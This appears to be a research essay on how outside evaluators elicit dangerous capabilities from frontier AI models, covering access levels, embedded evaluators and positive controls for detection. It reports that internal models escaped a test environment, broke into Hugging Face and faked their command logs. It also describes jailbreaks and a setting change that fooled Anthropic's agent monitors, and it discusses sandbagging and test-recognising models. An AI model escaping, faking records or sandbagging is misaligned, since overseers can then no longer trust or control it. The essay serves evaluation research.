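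Safeguards can also change the model under test. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the external filters that block dangerous requests. A team testing the public versions would have run into those filters.

The effect of limited time is harder to isolate, because outside teams that are short of time usually lack other things too. For example, METR's elicitation of o1 could have been incomplete because METR had only brief access or because it didn't know the model's tool formats.

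No pair of developer and outside results isolates the effect of skill. The evidence that outsiders have that skill is indirect but fairly good. Outside teams matched or beat Anthropic's programming scores with a plain scaffold, and Epoch AI improved its own set-up using public tools. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied it automatically across long conversations. But these are experienced organisations, so their results don't show whether a new team could do the same after reading the guidelines, which is what a fair test would measure.

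The known causes are also a biased sample. People could explain the large gaps because the developer had published the missing prompt, setting or scaffold, so naturally public material would have closed most of them. If a developer's advantage came from a secret technique, outsiders would see only an unexplained difference, like the last 4 points for GPT-5.4 mini, or no gap at all if the developer never published its score.

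## Would more access supply what the documents leave out?

Outside teams have sometimes gotten lower scores from a model than its developer did because they lacked the developer's prompt, settings or token budget. Better access would remove some of these disadvantages and let outsiders use techniques, such as fine-tuning, that the guidance mentions but many of them can't try. Evaluators would still have to work out which prompts and scaffolds suit the model, unless they could also read the developer's records or talk to its staff.

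### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make the term more concrete. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited ways to look inside the model or change it, and white-box access fully opens its internal workings. Each higher level also comes with more information.

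| Level | Access to the model | Information | Elicitation it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, a low-refusal version, a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, available tools, brief statements about the developer's own tests | Prompting, scaffolds, repeated sampling, testing without refusals |
| 2: grey-box | Also fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities | Also inference settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Training on similar tasks, copying the developer's settings, measuring rare answers |
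| 3: white-box | Also internal signals and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Also the design of the developer's scaffold, full test reports and transcripts | Looking for sandbagging, rebuilding the developer's scaffold |

The first level can provide very little information. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

The step to the second level of access probably helps elicitation the most, because it adds fine-tuning, the method that worked best in *The Elicitation Game*. Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 policies both called for fine-tuning, which an outside team with black-box access couldn't have done.

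Token probabilities are useful when success is rare. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 13% chance of never seeing the right one (0.98¹⁰⁰), while one who can read the probabilities sees the 2% after one query. Reading probabilities works less well for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of each answer then depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

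White-box access may do less to raise scores. *The Elicitation Game* found that activation steering, which requires this access, was ineffective. White-box access may be most useful for catching models that underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their behaviour, which makes black-box results harder to trust. Programs that read a model's internal signals might reveal this adaptation when its answers don't. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. They thought developers could already offer the second level of access without much security risk.

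They also recommend at least 20 business days for testing at the first two levels and more at the third. Twenty business days is about the month METR thought an experienced team would need for elicitation. In practice, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests, so they may not be able to use whatever else the developer gives them.

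The taxonomy is a poor guide to what elicitation needs most, because its levels reflect current practice and the risks to the developer. It puts the design of the developer's scaffold at the third level, next to the model's internal signals. Yet scaffolds and their settings explained several of the largest gaps between outsiders' and developers' scores, and OpenAI has already published the code for Codex. An evaluator with grey-box access could fine-tune a model and still give it tools in the wrong format. Developers can choose a different level for each component, so they could share a scaffold's design with evaluators who have only black-box access to the model.

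### What only the staff can explain

An evaluator with access to a developer's files can read whatever the developer wrote down. The table covers six practices that published guidance leaves to judgment, and compares what the files would supply with what the evaluator would still have to ask.

| Practice | What full access could supply | What an evaluator would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt design | The prompts in the developer's test reports | Which other prompts failed, and why |
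| Scaffold design | The scaffold's design | Which parts of it matter for this model |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model | Which data and settings worked |
| Low-refusal model | The model | Whether removing refusals damaged its abilities |
| Classifying failures | Full transcripts | Whether staff have seen the failure before and fixed it |
| When to stop | The developer's methods and results | Why the developer stopped there |

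Suppose an agent keeps abandoning a task after its third failed command. The evaluator reads the developer's transcripts and sees that the developer's scaffold avoids the problem but can't tell how. One of the developer's engineers could explain that the team tried four fixes, that three led the model to cheat, and that the fourth depends on how the scaffold words its error messages. Without that conversation, the evaluator might spend a week on the three bad fixes.

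How much an evaluator has to ask a developer's staff depends on what the staff write down. If they recorded failed attempts, as UK AISI's researchers do, an outsider could learn which prompts didn't work without speaking to anyone. Some of the information that now requires contact with staff could therefore be documented. Their judgment of a new failure is harder to document, because they may not know what they would say about it until they see it.

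### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper led by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

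On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

Critics object mainly to the limits on contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

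OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

These limits matter a lot for elicitation because the person who knows why a scaffold fails may be an engineer nobody put on a list, and an evaluator who doesn't know who has the answer can't ask for that person by name. Slack might also hold the closest thing to a record of failed prompts, if staff discuss them there as they work.

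### Do the proposals cover elicitation methods?

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the most direct contact with staff. It also asks for editorial control for evaluators and protection from retaliation. GovAI's paper adds that a developer should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell them the reason.

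| Organisation | Access for evaluators | Contact with staff | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November pilot) | Some of the resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and technical documentation | Discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible | METR can run its own "elicitation experiments" |
| Apollo Research | Access equivalent to an employee's | Pre-approved staff in its OpenAI pilot | Tests whether evaluations can elicit subversion |
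| GovAI | The same as staff who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers | Interviews, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels as options | Treats know-how about improving agents as a secret at risk |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Candid one-on-one conversations | Not mentioned |

The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't mention sharing elicitation methods, but its demand for the same "systems, data, tools" as senior staff could cover a developer's scaffolds and internal prompts. Evaluators would find it harder to use that demand to ask for an explanation that nobody has written down, though the condition on one-on-one conversations might help.

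Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for METR as allowing it to set its own priorities and "iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments" within one large training run. This lets METR use its own elicitation methods but doesn't give it OpenAI's. But METR will also see records of the model's attempts at tasks during training, which would presumably show which tool formats the model learned to use. METR lacked that information when it tested o1.

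Apollo Research uses "elicit" in a different sense. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes looking for cases in which models try to subvert their developers' controls. This measures what a model tends to do, not the most it can do, but a negative result has the same weakness as a low capability score, because evaluators with poor tests may find no subversion in a model that would attempt it elsewhere.

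In their GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues discuss the skill itself, but as something that could leak. They warn that tacit knowledge of how engineers improve agents' performance could help competitors or people who want to misuse models. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

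Those precautions are reasonable, but they could stop evaluators from learning about elicitation. If an assessment covers the monitoring of AI agents, the engineers who write the best scaffolds may count as unrelated staff. This is a real possibility because the current programmes focus on subjects other than elicitation. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, and GovAI's paper recommends starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants grey-box tests of whether its safeguards prevent models from helping with cyberattacks and biological threats. Evaluators doing those tests would have more reason to ask how to get the most out of a model.

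The simplest improvement to the embedded programme would be to give its evaluators the guidance on maximum elicitation that OpenAI already gives other outside evaluators, and to let them question the people who wrote it.

### What embedded evaluators have found

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, before the promises. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the exercise revealed several faults:

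- Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to examine it.
- The system missed the activity of subagents, which other agents start to do part of a task.
- Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when a monitor had a warning about the attack.

METR called the first fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that insiders' knowledge helps outsiders find things they would otherwise miss. But the exercise was about monitoring, so it doesn't show that the same knowledge would raise a capability score.

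In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They investigated an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used AI agents to help review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. When they had trouble interpreting the data, they asked how OpenAI had assembled it and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

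METR has also obtained unusual access without working on site. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about what they could do. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies had to approve any non-public information that appeared in the public one.

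The November pilots at OpenAI are too recent to have produced full results. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, so its work won't finish before March 2027. It plans to publish two reports.

### Access is not evidence

The Brookings think tank's *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. The objection in its title applies strongly to elicitation, because a safety argument depends on what a team tried and how well, and access determines only what the team could have tried.

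METR had DeepSeek-V3's weights but did not fine-tune the model, so a reader who knew only that METR had white-box access could easily have overestimated how thoroughly METR tested it.

The records a developer supplies can also be incomplete or wrong. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to fake the record of their commands, which affected around 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood Research reviewed. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations on it. An evaluator who uses old transcripts to learn how a model fails would have the same difficulty.

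Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. For elicitation, the lack of resources is the more immediate problem. Two engineers with complete access and a week to work will probably leave most of the options untried.

Still, access sometimes improves results with little extra skill. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that monitors caught an average of 80% of the target behaviour when they could read an agent's reasoning, up from 52% when they could not. Fine-tuning access might help in a similar way if the developer also supplied a working recipe, but without one it mainly helps teams that already know how to write their own.

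### Could evaluators learn the skill by working there?

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that people can learn a skill from colleagues who couldn't write it down. An outsider who sits with the team testing a model can watch someone read a failed transcript, ask why they changed a line of the prompt, and see whether the change worked. Over several weeks, the outsider would see many such decisions, including mistakes that a finished guide would leave out. If elicitation is partly a craft, as UK AISI believes, this seems a better way to learn it than reading a checklist.

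Charnock and colleagues support part of this argument in their GovAI paper. They expect that interviewing staff and attending their meetings would reveal assumptions and implementation details that evaluators couldn't easily find otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum's advice that a developer's own assessors work with post-training teams depends on the same idea. But nobody seems to have measured how much such contact raises a model's score, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

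Learning from the developer can also make an evaluator less independent. OpenAI has described outside testing as a chance for teams to "apply their own methods", and a team that copies the developer's methods may copy its mistakes. If the developer's staff believe that a model can't use a certain tool, evaluators may accept this and never try it. They can reduce the risk by testing the model themselves before they ask for advice, and the developer might learn something from their results.

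Skill that evaluators pick up this way may also stay with them. Someone who works at several developers could notice that a scaffold from one company would help with another company's model. The January taxonomy lists such transfer as a security concern, because evaluators could unintentionally carry knowledge between competitors. Developers are therefore likely to use confidentiality agreements to prevent the exchange that would spread elicitation skill fastest.

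The rules on publication allow some sharing. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Elicitation advice is often easy to check. If an engineer says that a different error message stops the model from giving up, the evaluators can run the test with both messages and report the difference as their own finding. OpenAI could still ask them to remove confidential details, so the public might learn that a change raised the score by ten points without learning what the change was.

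## How can a team show that it elicited enough?

An evaluator can show that its techniques work without publishing them, by trying them on a model that certainly has the capability and reporting whether they elicit it. Similarly, chemists who test drinking water for lead also test a sample with added lead, called a positive control. If they miss the lead in that sample, nobody should trust their clean result for the drinking water.

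In elicitation, a positive control is a model that has a capability but doesn't readily show it. The team works on the model without knowing the answer, and someone can then check the team's result against it. METR's test of sufficiency has no such answer, so the team has to imagine what a better team would find. A positive control is also a stronger check than matching a developer's score, because that score may be too low.

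### What a negative result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much evidence a negative result provides. The calculation needs two numbers. The detection rate, *q*₁, is the probability that a procedure finds the capability in a model that has it. The false-positive rate, *q*₀, is the probability that the procedure seems to find it in a model that lacks it. A negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

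(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and their procedure has a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. With a detection rate of 80%, the procedure would miss 60 of the 300 and correctly clear 665 of the 700. So 60 of the 725 models with a negative result, or about 8%, would have the capability. With a detection rate of 40%, it would be 180 out of 845, or about 21%. Two teams could therefore report the same negative result but leave very different amounts of risk, because their detection rates differ.

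Whether 8% is low enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100, or about 1%. The table continues the same example.

| Detection rate | Probability of the capability after one negative result | Negative results needed to get below 1% |
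|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | No number is enough |
| 40% | 21% | 9 |
| 80% | 8% | 3 |
| 95% | 2% | 2 |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one test, not 100. To run another, the team has to start again without using anything from the first attempt, for example with a different person. Even then, two people who learned elicitation from the same guideline may miss the same things, so nine weak tests could provide much less evidence than the table suggests.

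The false-positive rate matters less here as long as it is low. Cutting it from 5% to zero would barely change the 8% figure, but increasing it to 50% would raise the figure to 15%. A procedure that succeeds equally often on capable and incapable models provides no evidence. False positives can occur when an agent cheats, or when fine-tuning teaches a model a skill it didn't have. A team therefore needs some control models that lack the capability, and Kaur expects the false-positive rate to be the harder of the two rates to estimate.

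According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

### Models with a hidden ability

To make a control, researchers need a model with an ability that they can verify but the testers can't easily see. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is still there. They planted the abilities themselves because researchers knew of only a few natural elicitation failures.

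On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less performance, no matter how many the researchers used.

When researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) still often worked, though less reliably. This matters for the most advanced models, because nobody can write a correct example of something that only the model can do.

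*The Elicitation Game* made the abilities harder to recover with circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it attempts a chosen task. According to its abstract, prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions from both these models and ordinary password-locked ones. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. A team that used only prompts might therefore pass a control test of multiple-choice questions but fail one on programming. Combining techniques also seemed to help.

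Fine-tuning methods differ too. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained some models that resisted reinforcement learning but quickly recovered when fine-tuned on correct examples. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of hidden ability the team measured it on.

### A blind test of a whole team

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a positive control for a working evaluation team, a game played by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability. The other three were normal apart from distracting features, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

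In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the five models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models.

| | Sandbagging models caught | Normal models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
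| Second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The team cleared only one model in the first phase, Cedar, which was hiding its ability on several kinds of task. Prompting had misled the team. Many of the prompts it tried, which included irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, improved normal models at least as much as sandbagging ones.

Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test was much more effective. It recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance, and the team identified Cedar in the second phase. But the team now missed Oak, which hid its ability only on hacking tasks, because it had no time to train on tasks that used tools. The researchers later found that training on those tasks would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. This is a good reason to test teams under realistic deadlines as well as their techniques.

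Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some normal models, which made it harder to tell which models were sandbagging. This matters less to a team that only wants to know what a model can do, since an attacker with the same access could make the same improvement. But the team still has to check what the model learned. Training on one winning game of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

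Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even with ten positive controls, a team that found the capability in eight could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. In the earlier example, the probability that a model has the capability after one negative result would then range from about 20% down to 1%.

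### Would a natural ability be as easy to find?

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. The password-locked model has already learned to do the task and only has to stop imitating a weaker one, so a single example can be enough. Many of the gaps between outsiders' and developers' scores had other causes, such as a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning or a token limit that ended tasks early. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't help evaluators estimate what a model would gain from tools or scaffolds. A team could therefore be very good at unlocking these models and still build poor agents.

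Planted abilities can also be unusually hard to find. In the auditing game, the first team was trying to win, and it trained its models so that they could underperform without having to reason about it. A real model might have to reason in writing about whether and how to underperform, which would give evaluators a chance to notice.

One reply is to use cases that researchers didn't create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. The researchers tuned their techniques on 10 questions and tested them on 90 others.

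Fine-tuning one small model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised the share of relevant facts it gave from 26% to 73%, counted across ten combined answers to each question. Putting 16 truthful answers in the prompt also helped, including with much larger models. These results support using fine-tuning and worked examples beyond planted cases, although no technique removed every false answer.

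But one technique made the censored models' answers less honest. It has the model continue the user's message instead of writing its own reply, and it had drawn out information in earlier studies, including some of models with planted secrets. A team that chose its methods only by their success on planted models could therefore have chosen badly. Casademunt and colleagues also tested knowledge that developers had suppressed on purpose, rather than skill, so their results don't show whether the same methods would reveal that a model can carry out a long hacking task.

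For skills like that, evaluators could turn past mistakes into controls. OpenAI's models did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles once testers turned on two settings. An outside team could start with the poor set-up and try to find the improvement without help. That would be much closer to its normal work than unlocking a password-locked model. The organisers would need cases that the team hadn't read about. They would also be limited to gaps that someone had already closed, so a good result wouldn't show that the team could find a capability everyone else had missed.

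### When a model recognises the test

Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. Kaur notes that if the target model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the detection rate on a control will be too optimistic.

Suppose a team has a detection rate of 80% on its controls, but the target model would recognise half of the tests and hide its ability in those. The team's real detection rate would be 40%. After a negative result, the team would put the probability of the capability at 8% when it should put it at 21%.

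The team could include controls that react to signs of a test. Oak partly did this, underperforming when its tool description had the usual format and doing better when the indentation changed. Fine-tuning on an example of the task still worked, which suggests that evaluators can sometimes recover an ability without knowing what triggers the underperformance. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a real model might do well wherever it suspected training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Controls can't rule this out, because the researchers who build them have to guess how a real model would behave.

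A failed control test is therefore usually more informative than a successful one. If a team can't recover an ability from an ordinary password-locked model, readers have good reason to doubt its other negative results. If the team succeeds, readers still have to judge how closely the control resembles the model being evaluated.

### What preregistration adds

A control test is also easy to misuse. A team could try several sets of controls and report only the set it did best on, or dismiss the controls as unfair after a poor result. Preregistration makes this harder. In PREP-Eval, evaluators set out their goals, methods and analysis in the first three of six phases, then submit the plan to a repository that records the date.

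Kaur recommends preregistering the harms the team will test for, the rate of harm it aims to detect, how it will choose its samples and what result would change the decision. The PREP-Eval checklists for planning an evaluation cover staff, computing and statistical analysis, but they have no item on how much effort the team will put into elicitation, so a team would have to add its own budget and stopping rule. For new evaluation methods, the checklists call for a plan to test whether the method works, which is the closest they come to a positive control.

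Preregistration doesn't make a team better at elicitation. A team could register a plan to try three mediocre prompts, follow it exactly and report a low score. Readers would know the team hadn't changed its plan to get that score, but they would have no reason to think the model couldn't do better. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory or practice on measuring what a system can do, as opposed to how it performed. They also say their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, which is a problem for outside teams that have only a week or two with a model before its release.

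Combining the two methods would give readers better evidence. A third party could prepare twelve models with a hidden capability, mix them with twelve that lack it, and require the team to identify at least eight of the models that have it. If the results are independent, a team with a true detection rate of 80% would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% about 6% of the time. Before starting, the team would promise to call any negative result on the real model inconclusive if it failed this test. It would also register a limit on false positives, so that it couldn't pass by reporting the capability in every model.

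This would take a lot of work. The second team in the auditing game spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that pace, 24 models would take one person about 29 working weeks, plus the time needed to build them. Teams could share some of this work. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a public benchmark of three families of models that keep secrets. Teams could practice on public models like these, but the final test would need new ones, just as a test set has to be separate from a development set.

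Some developers already do similar work for other purposes. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic trains models to misbehave and checks whether its monitoring catches them. A company that tested its elicitation this way could publish its detection and false-positive rates while keeping its prompts, scaffolds and training data private.
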